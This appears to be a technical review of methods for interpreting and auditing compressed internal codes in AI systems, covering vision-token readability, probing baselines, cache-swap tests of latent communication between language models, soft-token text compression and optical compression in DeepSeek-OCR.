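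The choice between cosine and inner product can change which word ranks first. Suppose the token is (4, 3), the vector for "red" is (0.8, 0.6) and the vector for "the" is (0, 5). The inner products are 5 for "red" and 15 for "the", so "the" ranks first because its vector is long. The cosines are 1 for "red" and 0.6 for "the", so "red" ranks first.

Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, applied vocabulary projection to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They ran 500 photographs through the model and used the last-layer state of each of the 173,173 vision tokens to rank the 151,665 vocabulary entries. They counted an entry as a match if it named any object that annotators had marked in the photograph. The top entry matched for 2.03 per cent of the tokens, and at least one of the top 30 matched for 21.72 per cent.

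When Cho and Kim ranked only 176 object words instead of the whole vocabulary, the same tokens scored 40.44 per cent for the top word and 89.24 per cent for the top 30. Part of the increase comes from having fewer words to choose from. If five of the 176 words fitted a photograph, 30 words drawn at random would include at least one of them about 61 per cent of the time, while a single random word would fit only 2.8 per cent of the time. The top-word score is therefore stronger evidence than the top-30 score, although a ranking that favoured common objects would also beat a random draw. The tokens probably carry information about objects, but other entries outrank the object words in the full vocabulary.

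Projection is also biased toward likely continuations because the output vectors serve to predict the next word, so the result may not describe the patch. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a picture of written text, where projection returned "potato" at the patch showing the word "couch".

LatentLens compares vision tokens with words in context. It first runs 2.99 million short descriptions of picture regions, such as "multiple cows standing in a field", through the language model. It stores the model's vectors for the words at eight layers, up to 20 for each vocabulary entry. To read a vision token, LatentLens finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it and returns each word with its phrase. For a patch of a church tower, one result was the word "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower.

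Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models. They built nine by pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the connecting network in these nine, using image captions. The other six were existing models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the results, showing it each picture with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, along with the five best-matching words. A token counted as readable if at least one word named something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. They also labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.68. Given these two figures, chance alone would have produced agreement in about 51 per cent of cases.

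| Method | What it compares the token with | Similarity | Readable tokens, average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with input vectors | Vocabulary entries as the model reads them | Cosine | 32% |
| Vocabulary projection | Vocabulary entries as the model predicts them | Inner product | 24% |
| LatentLens | Words in context, from eight layers | Cosine | 68% |

LatentLens results varied widely between models. The two Molmo models reached 86 and 78 per cent, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B reached only 33 to 35 per cent. The six existing models averaged about 58 per cent, so the nine with frozen encoders and language models, which had the least joint training, raised the overall average.

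### Why the verdict depends on the method

Much of the difference comes from the choice of reference vectors. Krojer and colleagues found that vision tokens entering the language model mostly resemble word vectors from its middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, rather than its input vectors. By that depth, a word's vector reflects the phrase around it, so vectors for isolated words are the wrong reference. Fan and colleagues obtained related evidence by retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B so that the vision tokens entered at a later layer. With entry at layer 5, its average score on a set of benchmarks was 53.3, compared with 52.7 for the original.

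The share of tokens that count as readable also depends on the scoring rule. Fan and colleagues compared tokens with input vectors too, but required a match with the annotated name of the object whose box contained the token. About 2 per cent of such tokens matched at the input, and about 10 per cent after the seventh layer. The comparable method in the table scored 32 per cent, but on different models and with a judge that accepted any related word. Under that judge's rules, the traffic-light token would count as readable if one of its five words were "car" and a car stood elsewhere in the street, even though the word would give no information about the colour of the light.

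All the phrases in the LatentLens collection describe pictures, so even a poor match may name something in the image. The size of the collection mattered less. In three of the models, 67.3 per cent of tokens counted as readable with LatentLens when it used 1 per cent of the stored vectors, compared with 71.6 per cent when it used all of them.

Readability also depended on the task the connecting network was trained on. When Krojer and colleagues trained it on a spatial task instead of captions, the share of readable tokens fell from 72 to about 38 per cent, and the new tokens shared none of their five nearest words with the old ones. Captioning trains the network to produce tokens that help the language model name what is in a picture, which may be why those tokens lie near suitable words. The spatial task did not train the network to do this, and its tokens were much harder to read, as we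 would expect from the argument about private codes.

Even with captions, the convention was partly arbitrary. Two connecting networks that differed only in their random seed produced equally readable tokens, but on average only 2.5 of the five nearest words were the same. A dictionary for one trained model may therefore be wrong for another trained with a different seed.

### Tokens with no image content

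Every token has a nearest word, even if it carries no information about the image. Fan and colleagues grouped vision tokens by similarity and found that about 40 per cent hardly change from one photograph to the next. Some of these are sink tokens, which have unusually large values in the vision encoder or attract much of the language model's attention. The sink tokens' nearest vocabulary entries were fragments such as "igh" and "jav". Others, about 30 per cent of all tokens, are dead tokens, which receive little attention and have no consistent nearest word. The remaining 60 per cent or so are alive tokens, whose content depends on the image.

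Fan and colleagues checked this grouping by removing tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B and averaging its scores on four kinds of task:

| Tokens removed | Average score | Score for locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| All sink tokens | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| All dead tokens | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| As many of the other tokens, chosen at random | 50.1 | 48.5 |

The last row is an important control because it shows that not every loss of this size is harmless. Near-identical vectors could still have faint differences that a decoder uses, as in CycleGAN's maps, but removing them did no harm on the benchmarks. An auditor of this model could reasonably concentrate on the alive tokens.

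One alive token can carry several kinds of information. Fan and colleagues drew objects small enough to fit into a single patch and asked the model to name them, give their colour and count them. It named six objects correctly, and for five of those it also got the colour and number right. Accuracy on colour dropped sharply when the object and background differed in colour, and wrong answers tended to give the background colour. A red lamp in a dark housing also differs in colour from its background, so finding "traffic light" among a token's nearest words would not show whether the token had kept the light's colour.

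### Fitting a probe and choosing a reference level

To use a probe, a researcher must choose the property in advance. To test for the colour of the traffic light, the researcher would collect labelled photographs, run them through the frozen encoder, and fit the probe on the resulting tokens. The researcher needs separate photographs for fitting the probe, choosing its best version, and computing the final score. A score on the fitting data would mean little, because with 4,096 numbers per token, a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,096 tokens if their vectors are linearly independent.

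The score also needs a reference level. If 70 per cent of the lights in the test photographs are red, a probe with 70 per cent accuracy may have learned nothing except to answer "red". A stricter baseline is another representation of the same input, such as the raw pixels. The usual procedure subtracts the baseline's score from the score of the code:

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B),

where φ(X) is the code, B is the baseline and Perf is the performance of a probe on held-out data. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can hide information when the code and the baseline capture different aspects of a property. Their alternative gives the baseline to both probes:

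Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The first probe receives the baseline and the code side by side. The second receives the baseline and a block of zeros.

Suppose a traffic light is red or green and faces either the car's own lane or a side street, with all four combinations equally common. If the baseline contains only the colour and the code contains only the direction, a probe on either one gets 1 bit about the situation, and the usual difference is 1 − 1 = 0. A probe on both gets 2 bits, so conditional probing gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is what the code adds to the baseline. When performance is measured as negative log loss, conditional probing estimates a conditional form of V-information.

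Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to two language models, using the vectors of isolated words as the baseline. In ELMo, the ordinary comparison gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech at the first contextual layer and 0.16 at the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between layers was information that the isolated words already supplied. In RoBERTa, too, information available only from context lasted into deeper layers than the ordinary comparison suggested. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

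Baselines can overturn a result completely. Kakati (2026), in *Shared Is Not Enough*, trained small image encoders on simulated pictures of particles depositing energy in a block of lead. The simulator records how each particle's energy spread out, which Kakati calls its shape, so a probe can learn to predict it. Kakati fitted the main probe on 10,000 images, chose its best version on 1,000 and scored it on another 1,000. The score is

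d = (median error when always guessing the median) − (median error of the probe).

Guessing the median gave an error of 0.665, so a score of 0.1 means that the probe removed about 15 per cent of it.

Kakati compared several training methods. I-JEPA hides parts of an image and trains the encoder together with a second network, the predictor, which must predict the code of the hidden parts from the visible ones. SimCLR trains the encoder to give two views of the same scene similar codes and different scenes dissimilar ones. The table shows the median scores for shape, with an encoder that had received no training at all as a reference:

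| Encoder | Main probe (85,189 parameters) | Small probe (7,811 parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, default predictor | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| SimCLR | 0.153 | 0.078 |
| I-JEPA, wider predictor | 0.233 | 0.154 |
| Untrained | 0.310 | 0.074 or more |

With the main probe, the untrained encoder beat every trained one. The best median among the trained encoders was 0.283, from a masked autoencoder, in which an encoder and decoder learn jointly to rebuild hidden pixels. A probe on the raw image patches, with no encoder, scored 0.322. Compared with guessing, the main probe removes 47 per cent of the error when applied to the output of random weights and 35 per cent when applied to an encoder that scored 0.233. Without the random-weights result, the 35 per cent would suggest that this encoder had learned about shape.

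A likely explanation is that random weights mix the pixels without discarding much, and a large probe can undo the mixing. Training may remove some of the information or only make it harder to extract, and Kakati could not tell which. With the small probe, the wider I-JEPA model was instead ahead of the untrained encoder, but the untrained encoder's probe was still improving when probe training ended.

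The reference level therefore depends on the probe's size, and also on how long it trains. The main probe reached its best result within 5,400 steps on the trained encoders but needed 11,700 to 39,300 steps on the untrained ones. Stopping at 5,400 steps would have set the reference too low.

The network trained alongside an encoder, here a predictor, can also change what outsiders can recover from the encoder's code. Doubling the predictor's width raised the readability of shape from 0.061 to 0.233, even though the probe never reads the predictor. These experiments used one simulator and encoders with only 0.7 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

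### From removing tokens to swapping them

Neither word comparisons nor probes show whether the decoder uses the information in a token. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and did not test whether the words LatentLens finds have any bearing on the model's answers. In the nine models they built, tokens from DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, were about as readable as tokens from the other encoders. Yet the models using DINOv2 wrote worse captions, which were rated 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the other models.

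The crudest way to test whether a model uses a code is to delete it. Cho and Kim deleted all the vision tokens but kept the model's caption. On average, the model scored objects in the photograph higher than absent objects when it had the tokens, and lower when it didn't. But at the 190 points where the model had named an absent object, absent objects scored higher even with the tokens. The model uses the tokens, but patterns learned from text can outweigh them.

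Deleting a code removes its content and also gives the decoder an input of an unfamiliar form. A better test replaces the code with one that the same encoder produced for another example, so the form is normal but the content comes from a different input. If the answer doesn't change, the decoder did not need the specific content of the original.

Researchers have carried out this test most thoroughly on language models that send each other internal states instead of text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods of this kind, which send input vectors, the hidden states of intermediate layers, or key-value caches (the vectors that each layer stores for earlier tokens so that the model can refer back to them). The sender acts as the encoder and the receiver as the decoder, although the two are often copies of one existing model rather than a jointly trained pair. Liu argues that a hidden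 state can hold over 40,000 bits, compared with about 15 for a word token, but notes that people cannot read such messages without extra tools.

### When the right message makes a difference

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested a system called LatentMAS, in which the receiver gets the sender's whole cache. Its developers credit their improved results to the "latent thoughts" in the cache. Cheng and colleagues measured the pairing effect,

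τ = E[Y | the example's own cache] − E[Y | another example's cache],

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over examples. They shuffled the caches within a batch so that no example kept its own. Both conditions therefore used exactly the same caches, and only the pairing with questions differed. They also tried caches filled with zeros, and random caches with the same mean and spread as real ones.

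In one set of tests, the receiver needed information from the sender to answer. The sender's prompt contained four made-up facts of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to match a given word to one of four names. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender's prompt contained irrelevant facts, the receiver got 23 to 25 per cent right, which is about chance.

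With another example's cache, the model got only 11 per cent right. It did worse than guessing because it relied on the other example's facts, and about 64 per cent of its answers matched that example's answer. The pairing effect ranged from 61 to 91 percentage points across the five models that Cheng and colleagues tested, and it remained large when they put the facts into short paragraphs of prose.

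They then turned to standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problems alone:

| Model | Test | Own cache | Another example's cache | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 90.76% | 89.24% | +1.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 93.68% | 93.68% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge (science) | 96.60% | 96.96% | −0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA (medicine) | 75.20% | 74.80% | +0.40 |
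| Mistral-Nemo-12B | GSM8K | 79.20% | 80.32% | −1.12 |

The right cache gave a detectable advantage in only one of the nine combinations of model and test, the 1.52 points in the first row. Because a real difference could have gone undetected, Cheng and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out an effect of 2.8 points or more in either direction. They chose 2.8 because LatentMAS's developers had reported an average gain of 2.8 per cent. They could rule out such an effect in all seven Qwen combinations but not in the two with Mistral-Nemo. The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions came from public training sets, so the receivers may have seen some of them before and needed less help from the sender.

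On MedQA, the receiver needed a normally formed cache but made little or no use of the contents of the sender's cache. Replacing that cache with one from an unrelated question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, while filling it with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points and random caches reduced it to zero. The choice of replacement matters because the result with zeros alone would have looked like strong evidence that the receiver was using the sender's thoughts.

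Cheng and colleagues also gave the made-up facts to two other released systems. C2C translates the sender's cache for a different model through a learned network, and KVComm passes on only some of the layers, 11 of 36 in this test. The figures are averages over three runs, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver:

| System | Right cache | Another example's cache | Cache filled with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
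| LatentMAS | 100.0% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| C2C | 23.0% | 22.7% | 6.0% |

C2C's accuracy was 17 points higher with the right cache than with zeros, so it would pass a test that made only that comparison. But the right cache did no better than another example's cache, and accuracy with either was close to guessing. The receiver therefore made no detectable use of any facts the translated cache carried. KVComm transferred some of the content, which added about 9 points of accuracy, although its layers had been selected on questions of the same kind. Each result applies to one released configuration of the system.

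### Separating presence, content and sender

Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, a conference paper that circulated in 2026, made a finer set of comparisons on LatentMAS. The receiver got the message for the current example, a message of similar length from another example, a message it had generated itself with the same amount of computation, or no message. Zhang and Emu defined five measures:

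| Measure | What it compares | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and whether the sender's answer was right | Does the message carry information about the sender? |
| Positive listening | Predictions with the current message and with none | Does having a message change the receiver's predictions? |
| Causal influence of communication | Predictions with the current message and with another example's | Does it matter which message arrives? |
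| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the current message and with another example's | Does the right content improve the answers? |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the current message and with a self-generated one | Does a separate sender add anything? |

Positive signalling is a probe and doesn't measure whether the receiver uses the message. Positive listening and causal influence measure how much the message changes the receiver's probabilities, but these changes don't necessarily improve its answers. In several runs on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, the message strongly affected the receiver's first word without improving accuracy.

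The total effect of a message on accuracy splits exactly into two parts:

U(current) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(current) − U(other)],

where U is the average accuracy in each condition. The first bracket is the effect of receiving a message from the wrong example, and the second is the content-attributable gain. In percentage points, the results were:

| Test | Model | Total effect | Effect of another example's message | Gain from the right content |
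|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

The total in the first row is near zero because two larger effects nearly cancel. Receiving any message made the 4B model worse at GSM8K, but the right content made up for most of the loss. On MATH-500, more than half of each improvement remained when the message came from a different problem. The content gain was clearly positive for the 4B model on GSM8K and MATH-500, but not for the 8B model on any test.

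On GSM8K, the 4B receiver did about as well with a message it generated itself as with the sender's, so useful content did not always require a separate sender. On MATH-500, the 8B receiver scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, but that was one run on 40 problems, so the difference is only four problems.

The two audits measured different content gains for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 5.17 points in one and 1.52 in the other. Cheng and colleagues' estimate is more precise because they used 2,500 answers per condition, while Zhang and Emu used 300. Differences in the questions and settings may also have contributed to the gap. Both audits found that comparing accuracy with and without a message cannot show whether the receiver used the message's content.

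The same design would work for the traffic light. A researcher could replace the tokens around the light with those from a photograph where it is green, and check whether the answer changes from "red" to "green". Replacing a single token may not be enough, because self-attention in the encoder can spread information about the colour to neighbouring tokens. In Qwen3-VL, the researcher would also have to replace the features that DeepStack adds to the first three layers.

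The photograph should contain no other clue to the answer, such as waiting cars. Otherwise, the model could answer without using the light, just as the receivers solved the benchmark problems without the sender's content. As a control, the researcher should also insert tokens from another photograph with a red light. If this also changes the answer, the model is reacting to the mismatch between the tokens and the rest of the picture rather than to the colour.

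## Turning a compressed code back into text or pictures

Probes and token swaps require access to the model and some skill in interpreting the results, whereas anyone can understand the output of a decoder that turns the code back into text or a picture. But a decoder trained on ordinary text or photographs also learns what they usually contain. When the code leaves out a detail, the decoder fills in a likely one, and the output looks as complete as if the code had contained it.

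Suppose a photographed contract gives the tenant 19 days to pay, but "14 days" appeared in this clause 50 times as often as "19 days" in the decoder's training data. The code is blurred but still favours "19", because a contract with "19" is five times as likely to produce this code as a contract with "14". Together, these ratios give odds of 50 to 5, or 10 to 1, in favour of "14", so a well-trained decoder writes "14". The training loss rewards this choice because it is right in ten out of eleven cases with this code, although it is wrong for this contract.

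A file compressor such as ZIP also exploits regularities, but it uses more bits for unusual passages and so restores the original exactly. The systems described below discard information, and nothing in their codes marks where.

### Compressing long text into soft tokens

A language model stores a set of vectors for every token it reads, so long documents and conversations take up a lot of memory. Soft-token compression replaces the text with a few continuous vectors, called soft tokens, gist tokens or memory tokens. Each vector stands for a stretch of text but doesn't correspond to any word.

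Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *FlexComp*, describe the usual design. The encoder E is a copy of the language model with some additional trainable weights. It processes the text c together with K trainable vectors, and its outputs for those vectors are the code. The decoder D, the original language model, stays frozen and reads the code in place of the text. Training has two stages, which minimise these average losses:

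Pretraining: E_c[ ℓ(D(E(c; K)), t(c)) ]

Fine-tuning: E_(c,q,a)[ ℓ(D(E(c; K), q), a) ]

Here ℓ is the loss on the decoder's output, q is a question about the text and a is the correct answer. In an autoencoding compressor, the pretraining target t(c) is the text itself, so the encoder learns to produce vectors from which the decoder can reconstruct it. Other compressors use the text's continuation as the target. Since the decoder is frozen, only the encoder adapts. It can use any vectors that make the decoder produce the right words, even if those vectors don't resemble words.

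Zhao and colleagues trained three such compressors on top of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, and cut the text into pieces of 510 tokens. The table shows the average F1 score on six question-answering datasets, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answers and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Soft tokens per 510 text tokens | Compression ratio | ICAE | 500xCompressor | SAC |
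|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 15× | 44.7 | 49.1 | 54.9 |
| 10 | 51× | 41.2 | 43.1 | 46.3 |
| 1 | 510× | 36.9 | 34.6 | 39.1 |

SAC keeps 71 per cent of its score when the code shrinks from 34 vectors to one. However, the decoder also receives the question and can use what it learned in training, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the vector contained that answer. Replacing the vector with one from another passage, as in the tests of LatentMAS, would show how much the correct vector contributes.

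The number of vectors needed also varies widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Zhao and colleagues looked at about 183,000 training questions that a compressor could answer with 34 vectors. For 61 per cent of them, one vector did about as well, but 21 per cent needed all 34. In some cases, one vector led to the right answer and 34 did not, which they attribute to surface details that misled the decoder.

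A single vector has enough room for the whole 510-token passage. Each of the model's vectors has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at sixteen bits per number. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, the passage needs at most about 8,670 bits. Detail is lost because training has not taught the encoder to store it in a form the decoder can use.

Even ideal training cannot recover what the code has no room for. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, derive a lower bound on the probability of error P when a compressed memory holds only B bits:

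P ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂ N

Y is the answer, H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty about it in bits once the question Q is known, and N is the number of possible answers. If the answer is one of 1,024 equally likely passwords and the memory holds 4 bits, the lower bound on the error rate is (10 − 4 − 1)/10, or 50 per cent. The true minimum is 98.4 per cent, because four bits can distinguish only 16 of the passwords. The bound hardly restricts soft tokens, which have tens of thousands of bits, but it explains why the same degree of compression can leave a summary usable and a password unrecoverable.

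### Lost details and crowded gist tokens

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UniGist*, studied gist tokens that the model inserts into the text at regular intervals, one for every few ordinary tokens. The model later discards its stored vectors for the ordinary tokens and keeps those for the gist tokens. The table shows scores for Llama-3.1-8B with one gist token for every four text tokens:

| Method | Synthetic recall | Questions on retrieved passages | Summaries | Average of six task types |
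|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 99.3 | 74.5 | 28.9 | 63.9 |
| AutoCompressors | 23.2 | 64.7 | 16.5 | 33.6 |
| Activation Beacon | 61.8 | 67.9 | 21.0 | 51.8 |
| UniGist | 91.3 | 71.3 | 22.9 | 60.4 |

AutoCompressors kept 87 per cent of the uncompressed score on retrieved passages but only 23 per cent on synthetic recall, probably because a model can often guess an answer about the real world from a rough idea of the passage but cannot guess an arbitrary detail. A developer who tested only questions about real passages would have overestimated how much the gist tokens preserved.

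Deng and colleagues trace much of the loss to how earlier methods were trained. These methods process text in chunks, and the model can still attend to the uncompressed words in the current chunk. Toward the end of a chunk, the nearby words are enough to predict the next one, so training does little to teach the model to use the gist tokens from earlier chunks. In one such trained model, most attention stayed within the current chunk even when the relevant passage was in an earlier one. UniGist removes the chunks during training. Each token can attend to all earlier gist tokens but only to about 128 of the most recent ordinary tokens, so the model has to rely on the gist tokens for anything further back.

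*Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that the gist tokens in ICAE also had highly correlated attention patterns. Many of them drew on the same words, while other words received little attention from any of them. This happens because the attention formula makes each gist token's weights over the text add up to 1 separately, so the weight a gist token gives a passage doesn't fall when other gist tokens already attend to it.

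They replaced this step with a shared plan. If Π(t, k) is the amount that text position t sends to soft token k, the plan must satisfy

Σₖ Π(t, k) = ρₜ for every position, and Σₜ Π(t, k) = 1/K for every soft token,

where ρₜ is a learned weight for position t and all the weights add up to 1. With four soft tokens, each must receive exactly a quarter of the total. A passage with a combined weight of one quarter can fill one soft token or contribute a little to several, but it can't fill all four.

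Ye and colleagues found that a second source of loss is the choice of which layer's output to pass on. They trained a simple compressor on each layer's output separately, and answers were worst with the last layer, which most compressors use. Their method therefore combines several layers. Together, the two changes raised average F1 by up to 18.5 per cent over earlier soft-token methods, on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

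Researchers estimated how much of the text survives by measuring how well the decoder could reproduce it from the soft tokens. Methods with a higher reconstruction loss also did worse at answering questions. But the loss also depends on how well the decoder can predict the text without the code, so a predictable text gets a low loss even if the code is empty. Subtracting the loss with the code from the loss without it would correct for this and give the V-information for this decoder.

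### Deleting words instead

Another way to shorten text is to leave words out. Some methods use a language model to score how predictable each word is and drop the most predictable ones. According to Ye and colleagues, LLMLingua-2 instead trains a small classifier to imitate a larger model's choices. The shortened text is often ungrammatical, but a person can read exactly what the decoder received.

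Deletion can still mislead, as when a method drops "not" from "the tenant may not sublet" and reverses its meaning. Someone who has only the shortened text will not notice the omission, but they can see why the model concluded that subletting is allowed. With soft tokens, the same mistake would not be visible in the code. Colaco and Lahjouji accordingly describe the result of deletion as "lossy" and soft tokens as "opaque".

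Readable codes have lower compression ratios. Zhao and colleagues describe the ratios that word deletion can reach as typically modest compared with those of soft tokens. Deng and colleagues also tested four methods that keep the model's stored vectors for some of the original tokens and discard the rest. These methods scored only 18.6 to 31.6 on synthetic recall, probably because they had to select tokens before receiving the question.

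These experiments used research models, so they do not show whether any commercial product already passes on context in a form its users cannot read. The developer of such a product could offer users a decoded version, but the decoder might have filled gaps in that version too.

### Storing text as a picture

In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) compress text by first turning it into an image, to find out how few vision tokens a language model needs to recover a page. Their encoder cuts the page into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, turns them into vectors using attention limited to small windows, and then reduces the number of vectors by a factor of 16. A second network lets the remaining vectors exchange information across the whole page. A page scaled to 512 × 512 pixels has 1,024 patches and becomes 64 vision tokens, and one scaled to 640 × 640 pixels becomes 100. A language model then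 writes out the text from these tokens.

Wei and colleagues first trained the encoder with a small language model, then trained its second network jointly with the final decoder while keeping the earlier parts frozen. They tested the system on 100 English pages:

| Text tokens per page | Pages | Ratio with 64 vision tokens | Precision | Ratio with 100 vision tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
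| 600–700 | 7 | 10.5× | 96.5% | 6.7× | 98.5% |
| 700–800 | 28 | 11.8× | 93.8% | 7.5× | 97.3% |
| 800–900 | 28 | 13.2× | 83.8% | 8.5× | 96.8% |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 15.1× | 85.9% | 9.7× | 96.8% |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 16.5× | 79.3% | 10.6× | 91.5% |
| 1,100–1,200 | 8 | 17.7× | 76.4% | 11.3× | 89.8% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 19.7× | 59.1% | 12.6× | 87.1% |

The ratios count tokens, not bits. A text token is one of about 129,000 vocabulary entries, so it carries at most 17 bits, whereas each vector from the 16-fold reduction step has 1,024 numbers. The method gives the language model fewer positions to process, but the code may take up more bits than the text.

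Part of the loss happens before encoding. At about 4.5 characters per token, a page of 1,250 tokens has about 5,600 characters. A 512 × 512 pixel image of that page has about 47 pixels per character, a square less than 7 pixels wide, even without margins. Wei and colleagues also mention blurring as a possible reason for the decline.

They suggest that an assistant could make use of blurring by turning older parts of a conversation into images and shrinking them step by step. The old text would then take up fewer tokens and gradually fade. But this decoder might replace a lost name with a different one without any sign of doubt, whereas people often know when they have forgotten a name.

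### Pages of random letters

In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much of DeepSeek-OCR's precision depends on the decoder's knowledge of language. They rendered the text of 112 English pages as clean images, then made versions in which that knowledge would help less. In one version they replaced key words with absurd ones, and in another they shuffled the letters within a tenth of the words. In the most extreme version, every word was a string of 2 to 10 random letters in mixed case.

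| Text on the page | 64 vision tokens | 100 vision tokens | 256 vision tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd replacement words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

With 64 vision tokens, precision fell from about 90 per cent on ordinary words to 20 on random letters. The random letters are just as visible, but the decoder cannot predict them from one another, so it has to get each one from the code. As the number of vision tokens increased, the fall shrank to 68, 53 and then 36 points, which suggests that the decoder relies less on guessing when the code holds more detail.

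The errors had the same cause. DeepSeek-OCR wrote "Square" where the altered text had "Squeaker". It turned "ayreadl" into "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected". A reader would probably welcome the correction to "already", but "expected" is a fluent mistake that nobody could detect from the output alone.

To find out whether other systems also rely on predictable language, Liang and colleagues tested them on the same ordinary and random pages. PaddleOCR-v5, which locates pieces of text and recognises them separately, scored 94.4 per cent on the ordinary pages and 89.5 per cent on the random ones, so the random letters were legible. The only other system of this traditional kind, MinerU, treated the whole page as a single piece of text and scored below 10 per cent even on ordinary English. Among systems that generate text directly from the image, the size of the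 drop varied. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL fell from 98.7 to 56.8 per cent, but a 3-billion-parameter version of MonkeyOCR fell only from 97.4 to 80.0 per cent.

Liang and colleagues conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from linguistic guessing rather than visual recognition. Their numbers don't establish this, because some of the accuracy may depend on both together. If a code narrowed every word to three similar-looking candidates, a decoder with no knowledge of language would get a third of the words right, and one that used the context might get nearly all of them. With the context but not the code, it might get very few. Measuring what the decoder can guess by itself would require a further test that gives it another page's vision tokens.

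The random pages were also unfamiliar to the encoder, which had trained on real documents. Some of the drop may therefore come from a worse code rather than from the decoder no longer being able to guess the text. The test still shows that high precision on ordinary pages is poor evidence of precision on text that is hard to predict, such as names and account numbers.

Two other results in the critique are weaker evidence about the code. DeepSeek-OCR scored about 20 per cent on multiple-choice questions about the pages, close to chance with four options, but its decoder scored only 27.7 per cent when given the plain text. The decoder's inability to answer questions therefore explains the low score without any fault in the code. Liang and colleagues also rendered increasingly long stories as images and found that every mode collapsed between 8,500 and 10,500 tokens. Wei and colleagues had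 trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the collapse may be partly due to a limit on length.

The errors on shorter stories are more informative because they show that the decoder can keep writing English after it stops reproducing the page. With 256 vision tokens, the system copied the start of a story about an old phonograph almost perfectly at 2,500 text tokens. At 3,000, it began with an unrelated sentence about the growth of the internet.

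### Codes made for machines

Many cameras now record for software instead of people. In split computing, the camera or phone runs the first layers of a vision network and sends their output, called features, to a server that runs the rest. *Towards Large Model Feature Coding* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for this arrangement. The device has limited computing power, and the original picture can stay on the device, which helps privacy. The features also need compression, because they can take up more space than the picture. For DINOv3, a large vision encoder, the paper lists features of 1,029 vectors with 4,096 numbers each, or about 4.2 million numbers per image.

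The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), which develops video standards, has worked on video coding for machines, which compresses the picture to suit later analysis by software. It has also worked on feature coding for machines, which compresses the features directly and usually needs far fewer bits. According to *Machines Serve Human* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), features made for a particular task and network cannot be turned back into a picture good enough for people, because they have lost much of the texture, edges and exact colour. Even so, Pang and colleagues warn that sending features can give attackers more opportunities to extract sensitive information.

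Neither approach appears to be a fully settled standard. Zhang and colleagues (2025) called both "emerging standards", and *Visual Token Codec* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still described MPEG's feature coding as a standardisation effort.

Developers have tried several ways to serve both people and machines. The simplest is to compress a normal picture and let the software analyse the reconstruction. A person can then look at the same picture the software used, but it takes more bits. Another is to send two separate streams. Feng and colleagues also describe layered codecs, in which a base layer carries the features and an enhancement layer adds what a person needs, such as the texture of a face.

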